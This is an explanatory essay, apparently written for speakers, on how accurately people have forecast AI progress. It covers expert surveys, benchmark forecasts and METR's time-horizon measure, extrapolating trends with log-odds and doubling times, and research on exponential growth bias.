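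The 2016 survey also looks worse now than it did in 2023. Alexander could score only milestones that AI had reached or whose expected dates had passed, which excluded the hardest ones. The median forecast for when AI would prove new theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey, but AI had done it by autumn 2026. The 2016 researchers' errors depended heavily on the kind of task, however. They expected AI to match the best human laundry folders by about 2021, and it still had not done so when Alexander wrote.

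AI researchers' forecasts for human-level AI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The median date went from 2061 to 2059, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). A year later, it had moved 13 years earlier, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Nobody can check these dates against events yet, and they also change by decades depending on how the question is worded.

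Researchers who are optimistic about their field may be more likely to answer such surveys, a common criticism that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes among the surveys' limitations. If that happened here, AI researchers as a whole underestimated the pace of AI progress by even more than the surveys suggest.

### Forecasts that were accurate or too fast

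People who already follow AI closely have done much better over short periods. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked readers to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI analysed the answers from 421 people. Half of them expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were:

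| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two median forecasts were nearly exact, one was too high, and only the Cybench forecast was off by as much as 20 percentage points. The respondents also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of the ranges they were 80% sure of contained the true score. They did far better than the people in Alpert and Raiffa's experiments, though only about a third of the respondents gave usable ranges.

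The FrontierMath forecast was a little lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top score from 2% to about 25%. People who answered before the announcement were about 30% too low and people who answered afterwards were about 10% too high, so some of the errors cancelled out. Still, the respondents forecast 40% for the end of 2025, while Todd, answering later, forecast 32% for the end of 2026, so a better forecast than Todd's was possible with the information available.

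Persuading the AI Digest's readers to expect faster progress on benchmarks would have made most of them less accurate. They did need correcting on revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected them later.

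*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its predictions have held up well so far, but events have moved more slowly than it described. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 its estimate was 70% to 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). At 75% of the pace, something the scenario placed a year away would take 16 months.

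The exact percentage depends on how very different measures are combined. Averaging the 2025 predictions one by one, instead of by category, raises it from 65% to 75%. The scenario was also too high on some measures and too low on others. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. It also predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when by Todd's count Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Revenue is the only measure that almost every forecaster underestimated, including those who overestimated others.

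Forecasts about the economy as a whole have held up. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he reports that there have been none. The record supports telling an audience that the FrontierMath scores surprised nearly everyone, but not that mass unemployment will follow within a year. Large effects could still come, but over this period forecasters did not underestimate how soon they would arrive.

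Many prominent predictions set dates that were too early. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* marks both as false or mostly false. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses, including one that radiologists would become obsolete. The only hit was the Olympiad gold medal, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

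These lists are weak evidence of what a typical forecaster gets wrong. AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, and *2025 in AI predictions* notes that people who make striking short-term forecasts are more likely to expect a lot from AI. The lists are more useful for people who get their expectations from company leaders, because anyone who took Musk and Amodei literally needed to hear that things would take longer.

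### Why so many forecasts were too low

One possible reason is reliance on base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened in the past. Dramatic events are rare, so a forecaster who assumes they are unlikely will usually be right, and in the XPT the formula that assumed no change did as well as or better than individual forecasters. Relying on base rates in this way would also produce low probabilities for an Olympiad gold medal. This fits the superforecasters' results, but we can't tell from accuracy scores how they reasoned. A base rate can also be a rate of growth, and a forecaster who started from the rapid yearly rise in AI's maths scores would make a very different forecast from one who started from the fact that AI had never won a gold medal.

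Todd gives a different reason for his own misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. When growth is exponential, a halfway forecast can be far too low if the faster trend continues. Suppose a quantity used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. Over 28 months, it would grow 16-fold on the old trend and 128-fold on the new one. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 5.5 months would expect it to grow about 34-fold, roughly a quarter of what the new trend would give.

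Trend damping means forecasting that a trend will flatten more than a plain extension of the data implies. It isn't always a bias. In early 2025 there was little data on the faster trend, and Todd's forecasts would have been too high if that trend had faded. AI Digest readers who put too much weight on o3's sudden jump made the opposite error. If a forecaster missed because she doubted the acceleration, newer data would help her more than a lesson on exponential growth.

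Todd also treated equal percentage-point gains as equal progress. He thought of a rise in AI's score on a benchmark from 2% to 4% as the same size as a later rise from 10% to 12%. He now considers it the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings and are nearly equal in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A forecaster who makes this mistake will dismiss early progress as trivial and be surprised by what comes next. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both errors at the end of 2025, though this is one person's account of his own record.

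Old information caused some of the errors. The AI Digest gave its readers a partly outdated revenue figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But most of the error came from underestimating growth. Many readers expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, while revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

Some forecasters also mistook a current weakness for a lasting limit. Many AI Digest readers whose Cybench forecasts were too low argued that the benchmark was hard, without extrapolating the existing trend. Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and he thought they might be the wrong tool for the job. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he was probably right about the models of the time, but he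 now thinks language models are close to the best humans.

### Past accuracy and long-term risk

So far, the XPT offers no support for giving more weight to the risk estimates of the people who forecast AI's progress best. Participants who did better on the 38 short-term questions were about as worried about the long-term risks as those who did worse. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

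Those 38 questions covered climate technology and weapons as well as AI, so accuracy on AI alone might matter more than accuracy across the whole set. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%.

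## Choosing a trend and deciding how far to extend it

The forecasters who underestimated AI progress in mathematics and overestimated progress toward cheap hydrogen had past data on both, and had to decide how far each trend would continue. A speaker who shows an audience a graph of AI progress has to choose which trend to show, then decide how far to extend it. The main options are benchmark scores, the time horizon measured by METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems), training compute, revenue and real-world use.

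| Trend | What it measures | Latest value | When it stops being informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Share of very hard maths problems solved | 94% (September 2026) | Near 0% or 100% |
| Time horizon | Length of task AI completes, in human working time | About a work week (November 2026) | When the test has too few long tasks |
| Training compute | Calculations that go into training a model | Growing more than threefold a year | When ability stops following compute |
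| Annualised revenue | What customers pay | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (July 2026) | When prices change or the market fills up |
| Real-world use | Work that people hand to AI, and how much of it succeeds | 46% success on 2–4-hour research tasks at OpenAI (November 2026) | When people start delegating different work |

Benchmark scores are the easiest to explain, but they stop being useful soonest because AI gets close to the maximum score. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, so that harder tests can track progress after AI has nearly finished the easier ones. But the numbers have no everyday meaning. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores about 150 and Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 130, and a listener can't tell whether 20 points is a lot. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can, because no measure of AI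 has steps of equal size, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat. So a higher score suggests that a model is better without showing how much better.

Training compute is an input that researchers can estimate from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* says that compute and algorithmic efficiency (how much a developer gets from the same compute) are each growing more than threefold a year, but gives no source for its figures. Multiplied together, they amount to at least ninefold growth a year. Inferring what AI can do from this growth requires a second trend that links compute to ability.

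Revenue has the advantage that customers are spending their own money. But its growth will have to slow soon, whatever happens to the technology. If the 4.8-fold growth of 2025 continued, annual revenue of $100 billion would become $53 trillion in four years, more than the US economy produces in a year.

Data on real work come closest to what most audiences care about, but they are scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's own researchers use coding agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step programming work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That share could stay flat during rapid progress if researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve.

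Another option is to measure how much AI speeds people up. In a pilot with only one task, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The AI Futures Project now prefers speed-ups to time horizons for forecasting when AI will take over coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* extrapolates the speed-up minus one, because a speed-up of one means no help. A 1.5-fold speed-up therefore counts as 0.5, and doubling that to 1 gives a twofold speed-up.

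### Why bounded scores call for log-odds

A benchmark's percentage score rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top, even if the AI improves steadily. In the statistical model that Epoch AI uses to combine maths benchmarks, each AI has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a sharpness a, which measures how well the question separates strong systems from weak ones. The log-odds of a correct answer are a × (θ − b). If θ rises by the same amount every month, the log-odds rise in a straight line and the probability of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve. A benchmark contains questions of many difficulties, so its total score follows this curve only roughly.

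The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)):

| Score | Successes to failures | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.9 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 98% | 49 to 1 | 3.9 |

On a log-odds scale, going from 90% to 98% is as large a step as going from 2% to 10%. A straight line in log-odds also never passes 100%, unlike a rising straight line in percentages.

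Some test scores need adjusting before extrapolating. On a multiple-choice exam with four options, guessing gives 25%, so a raw score of 40% is (40 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 20% of the way from guessing to perfect. Faulty questions also lower the highest score any AI can be expected to reach.

### FrontierMath, worked through

The best FrontierMath score was 2% in late 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Suppose someone had used these two numbers to forecast the score nine months later, at the end of September 2026.

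In percentages, the score rose by 38.7 points in a year. Three quarters of that is 29 points, which gives a forecast of about 70%. In log-odds, the score rose from −3.89 to −0.38, a gain of 3.52. Three quarters of that is 2.64, which brings the log-odds to 2.26, a forecast of about 91%. The reported score was 94%.

The apparent clear advantage of log-odds here depends on where the line starts. Because of o3's sudden jump, 24% is also a fair figure for late 2024.

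| Score in late 2024 | Forecast from percentages | Forecast from log-odds | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| 24% (after o3) | 53% | 55% | 94% |

When the forecasts start from 24%, the two methods nearly agree, and both miss by about 40 points. Changing the method moves the forecast by at most 21 points, but changing the starting point moves the log-odds forecast by 36. Choosing the starting point means judging whether o3 was part of the trend or a one-off jump, and there is no formula for that. A forecaster with more than two data points should use them all, then drop the first or the last and check whether the forecast stays about the same.

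The scores also have to be comparable. FrontierMath has several tiers of difficulty, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) treats Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 as separate benchmarks. Todd gives 40% and 94% as points in one series, which suggests that they cover the same problems, but he doesn't name the tiers, so his example is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a test of it. S-curve reasoning can also lead to forecasts that are too high. According to Epoch AI, some of the forecasters who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified had argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve.

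### METR's time horizon

A measure with no upper limit avoids the squeeze near 100%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed the length of task that an AI can complete, partly because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

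1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. Each AI attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%, and is always shorter.

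Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The AI's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon is not equivalent to a day's work by an experienced employee.

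METR's estimates have become much less certain as AI models have become able to solve most of its longest tasks. In February 2026, the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is about 12 times the bottom, a gap of more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Only 19 of the tasks were longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

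*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The update added much longer tasks, but for most of them the time a person would need is an estimate.

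The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR overestimates every task's time by the same factor, the trend line shifts up without getting steeper. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for example if METR had recruited better people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that.

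Equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Among tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Very long horizons may not mean much. Cotra points out that a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs, much as a hundred-question arithmetic test is a hundred 30-second tasks. An AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to make progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because someone still has to keep the whole project in mind.

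### How much the doubling time matters

By April 2026 the best 80% horizon was 3 hours. The table extends it at three different rates.

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | Time to reach 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 24 hours | 192 hours | 15 months |
| 7 months | 9.8 hours | 32 hours | 26 months |
| 12 months | 6 hours | 12 hours | 45 months |

After one year, AI could complete tasks four times as long at the fastest rate as at the slowest, and after two years, 16 times as long. At the fastest rate, in mid-2027 AI would reliably complete a task that takes a person a work week, but at the slowest it would not do so until early 2030.

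The published doubling times differ mainly because they cover different periods. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. Fitting the line from 2019 therefore gives a slower forecast than fitting it from 2024, and a speaker should show both because people can choose the start date that gives the forecast they want. Forecasters who follow the data closely also revise the doubling time they use. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. This was one reason Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

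There is good evidence for the faster rate, at least in coding and maths. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four data series and checked how well each predicted the later part. Three of the series, including METR's, had sped up. The best description of these was a pair of straight lines, one for earlier models and one, two to three times as steep, for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth series showed no acceleration. It came from WeirdML, a test that allows an AI only five attempts and no outside tools. Several accelerating curves fitted the first three series about equally well, so Epoch AI could not pin down a growth rate. Curves that fit the past data equally well can give very different forecasts for 2028, and one of these, the hyperbolic curve, reaches infinity on a finite date.

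### Will the trend continue?

The simplest reason to expect the trend to continue is that it has held since 2019. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* argues that several long-running trends would have to nearly stop to prevent explosive change, and that even a fivefold slowdown would not be enough. But a fivefold slowdown would matter a great deal for planning, because the horizon would double every 20 months instead of every four, and would take more than six years to grow from 3 hours to 40 instead of 15 months.

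Sceptics are right that exponential growth always ends, but that doesn't tell us when. What looks like an exponential is often the start of an S-curve, which flattens as it nears a limit. On a standard S-curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the limit has been reached. At a time horizon of 12 hours, growth would be only 1.2% slower than on a pure exponential if the limit were 1,000 hours, and 12% slower if it were 100 hours. Neither slowdown would be visible in data as noisy as METR's. METR doesn't fit an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny changes in the data produce very different limits.

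Critics make a stronger objection when they name what will run out. For example, companies cannot triple their computing power every year indefinitely, and the AI Futures Project expects the growth of both training compute and the human workforce to slow. If compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year and the time horizon depends on their product, a drop in compute growth to 1.7-fold a year would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from 4 months to a little over 5.

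AI itself may make up for the shortage of researchers. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's progress was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from going further, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In response to the assessment, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for AI that could replace a company's researchers to 2027. However, outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

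Even if the estimate is right, it also shows that a modest acceleration takes a large increase in research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) guesses that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires making every researcher about ten times faster. Researchers improve AI's methods but not the amount of training compute, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Keeping up even the doubled pace would take ever more help from AI.

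The objection with the most direct evidence is that extrapolating from benchmarks overstates what AI can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. According to Faisal's summary, the real horizons at an 80% success rate were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) offers similar evidence. Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it sets for employees.

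Part of the gap comes from requiring 80% reliability. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably around two hours, compared with 16 minutes at 80%. Some delegated tasks may also be impossible. If 15% are, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies.

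If the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons stays constant, it delays the trend without changing its slope. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from very different levels, which is consistent with a constant gap. A widening gap would undermine the extrapolation much more, and Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether the gap is widening, but the comparison is important to keep tracking.

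The gap could plausibly last, because companies train AI by rewarding it for correct answers, which works best when a computer can check them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a harder test in METR's update, in which models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers to use. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful. But Faisal notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. AI seems to be improving at judgement too, from a lower starting point and at an unknown rate.

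Finally, new technologies spread slowly. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, and so far AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment. This is a good reason to be cautious about predicting rapid change in the economy as a whole. It applies less to AI companies' use of their own systems, because they can use a new model before anyone else can.

### The outside view and its comparison classes

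Taking the outside view means judging a case by how a set of similar cases, called the comparison class, turned out, instead of by its own details. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) gives the sceptical argument from the outside view, which is that extraordinary things rarely happen, and people who expect superintelligence within a few years are predicting the largest and fastest change in history. He finds this persuasive but not decisive, partly because AI fits several comparison classes.

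| Comparison class | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Predictions that the world will soon change completely | Nearly all were wrong |
| Technologies such as electricity and the internet | Large effects, after decades |
| Early Covid-19 and solar power | People underestimated steady exponential growth |
| Hydrogen and carbon capture in the 2022 tournament | Forecasters expected too much |

People can get the answer they want by choosing which past trend to compare AI with. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* uses Covid-19 and solar power as examples, which are memorable because the growth continued. A sceptic could respond with the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose for decades and then stopped rising.

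The choice of which years to count matters even within a single data series. Under a rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that hasn't happened in n years has a 1 / (n + 2) chance of happening in the next. The time horizon has grown for seven years without slowing, which gives a one-in-nine chance (11%) of a slowdown next year. Counting only 2024 and 2025, the first two full years of the faster trend, gives a one-in-four chance.

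It helps to use a separate reference class for each claim. Past years of AI progress are a reasonable guide to next year's time horizon, but the history of electricity is a better guide to how soon AI will transform the economy. If two classes seem equally suitable and give different answers, the forecast should be wide enough to include both.

### Stating a range

Epoch AI compared its curves mainly on how well they predicted the next six months, because there was too little data to test them much further ahead. A forecast for one or two years already has little testing behind it, and one for ten years depends almost entirely on assumptions about what will keep the trend going.

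A useful forecast includes the measure, the starting value, the assumed growth, the date and the probability. For example, a forecaster could write, "In April 2026 the best AI systems completed three-hour software tasks 80% of the time. If that task length keeps doubling every 3.6 to 7 months, it will be 10 to 30 hours in April 2027. I think there is a 70% chance it lands in that range, a 20% chance it is higher and a 10% chance it is lower, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development."

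Even specialists often give ranges that are too narrow. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By March she was guessing more than 100 hours. METR's November estimate of about a work week is already near the top of her original range.

The speaker should also say in advance what would change her mind. A result below 6 hours in April 2027 would mean the time horizon had taken more than a year to double, which would be strong evidence against the faster trend. A result above 30 hours would mean it had doubled even faster than every 3.6 months. Since METR might change its tasks again or run out of hard ones, she should also name a second measure now, such as the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks. If that rate on similar work is still about 46% in a year while the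 time horizon has grown severalfold, her audience should give the time horizon less weight as a guide to real work.

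## Showing growth so that people can project it

A well-chosen trend is of little use to an audience that can't extend it. People extend straight lines fairly well, but most greatly underestimate exponential growth, an error called exponential growth bias. Some easy changes to how a speaker presents the numbers reduce this bias, at least for epidemics and savings.

### What the bias looks like

Psychologists have studied the bias since 1975, when Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue short series of numbers such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so if these are yearly measurements of pollution, the value four years after the last one should be about 8,100.

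People answered as if they knew they had to multiply but used far too small a multiplier. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) summarises the 1975 results with a formula. If the true yearly growth factor is e^b, people behave as if it were α × e^(βb). β is the share of the growth they take into account, typically less than 0.2, and α is their general willingness to name large numbers, usually 1 or slightly more. In the pollution series, b is 1. With β at 0.2 and α at 1, a person multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and arrives at about 330. Adding the latest yearly increase of 93 four times would have given a better answer, 520.

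The exact figures from this period call for some caution. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls a seminal early study of the bias "seriously flawed", although researchers cite it increasingly often. Hamann also sees the case as a reminder that even experienced researchers can underestimate exponential growth. But the general finding doesn't depend on any one study, because later researchers have found the same error with other tasks and other people.

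Economists became interested because debts and savings grow exponentially too. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) used US household surveys that asked people how much they would expect to repay in total if they bought $1,000 worth of furniture in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Suppose someone expects to repay $1,200. The annual rate is about 35%, because she owes the full $1,000 only for the first month, but it is easy to answer 20%. According to *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID‑19?* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022), Stango and Zinman found that people with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less. This is a correlation, so something else, such as a general difficulty with money, could explain part of it.

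Education doesn't reliably protect people from exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a systematic review protocol, notes that the bias also occurs among people with advanced training in mathematics. People are also poor judges of when they need help. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered to sell participants help with the arithmetic and found that the amount they would pay had little to do with how much the help would improve their answers. A speaker therefore can't count on the listeners who most need help to seek it.

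### More doublings, more underestimates

The bias gets worse as total growth increases. In Study 3 of his dissertation, Meikle varied the growth rate and the number of years, aiming for about 75 people in each condition. At 10% growth over 20 years, 61% of participants underestimated the result. At 50% growth over 40 years, all of them did.

The first result is fairly mild, because about half of unbiased guesses would also be too low, and 61% isn't far above that. The second task is extreme, because a quantity that grows by 50% a year for 40 years ends up 11 million times as large, and almost any cautious guess will be too low. The percentages also don't show how far off people were.

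Counting doublings makes it easier to compare the two tasks and relate them to AI. The milder task involves just under three doublings and the extreme one more than 23. An AI time horizon that doubles every four to seven months will double between three and a half and six times in two years. A two-year AI forecast is therefore much closer to the milder task, despite AI's far higher yearly growth rate. An audience will probably underestimate that growth, but not as badly as the most dramatic results suggest.

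### Doubling times in place of growth rates

The best-supported remedy is to say how long a quantity takes to double instead of giving its percentage growth. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested this on 459 non-STEM students at Swiss universities on 25 and 26 March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools and non-essential shops.

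The students read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Some learned that cases grew by 26% a day, others that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate. They also read that measures such as hand-washing and distancing would slow the growth to 9% a day, or one doubling every eight days. Half of them estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and the other half estimated how long the country would take to reach a million. Schonger and Sele asked them not to use calculators and paid everyone the same, so nobody gained by cheating.

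The table shows the median answers, with the share of students who underestimated the growth, or the benefit of slowing it, in brackets.

| Question | Correct answer | With growth rates | With doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast spread | 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days, slow spread | 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases avoided by slowing the spread | 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
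| Days to reach 1 million, fast spread | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Days to reach 1 million, slow spread | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
| Days gained by slowing the spread | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

On the first question, giving students doubling times instead of growth rates raised the median answer 17-fold. That median was still only about a quarter of the correct figure, and two thirds of the students needed more help than doubling times gave them. The growth-rate group did hardly better than someone who adds 26% of the original 974 cases every day, which gives about 8,600 after 30 days.

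Asking for a date worked even better than changing how the growth was worded. When growth was described in doubling times, the median student gave exactly the right number of days on all three questions. Part of the reason is mathematical. A student who thinks cases double every four days instead of three will say the country reaches a million cases after 40 days instead of 30, which is a third too long. If she estimates the number of cases after 30 days instead, the same mistake gives about 176,000, which is 82% too low. Asking for a date therefore leads to smaller errors, even if people don't understand growth any better.

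For this reason, "When will AI be able to do a week-long task?" is probably a better question for an audience than "How long a task will AI be able to do in 2028?" Asking when also suits policies that would slow AI down, since people did worst when estimating how many cases a slower spread would avoid.

Schonger and Sele judged each format by how few people underestimated the growth, so a format that made people overestimate it would also score well. The medians suggest this wasn't a serious problem, though the doubling-time group's median estimate of cases in the slow spread was slightly too high. The participants were also young and well educated, so a different audience might do worse.

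Many trends can also be reworded so that they describe something shrinking instead of growing. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found that people made much smaller errors with shrinking series than with growing ones, in both numbers and graphs. A speaker could show the falling price of a fixed amount of computing instead of the rising amount that a dollar buys. But even with numbers, only about a quarter of the participants gave correct answers, so this too is a partial remedy.

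### Warnings and small steps

Breaking a long forecast into short ones also helps, though early research suggested otherwise. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted with Americans in the second half of March 2020.

The first study measured the bias by having participants guess the total number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, underestimating the growth by about 46%. Because their early guesses were too high, the error wasn't simply a belief that the virus was rare. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did.

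In the second study, a randomly chosen half of the participants first read a short warning that many people wrongly think cases increase at a steady pace, when the number of US patients was actually doubling every three days. Everyone then guessed the number of cases on each day of the past week. The warning made the guesses curve upwards more, but it only partly removed the bias. The people who read it also supported social distancing more.

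The text also gave the doubling time, so this doesn't show that a warning works on its own. Schonger and Sele found that students who knew about exponential growth bias still drastically underestimated the growth. A warning may also produce a demand effect, in which participants change their answers to fit what they think the researcher wants. People who have just read that most people guess too low can raise their numbers without understanding anything new, and they might also do so for a trend that isn't exponential.

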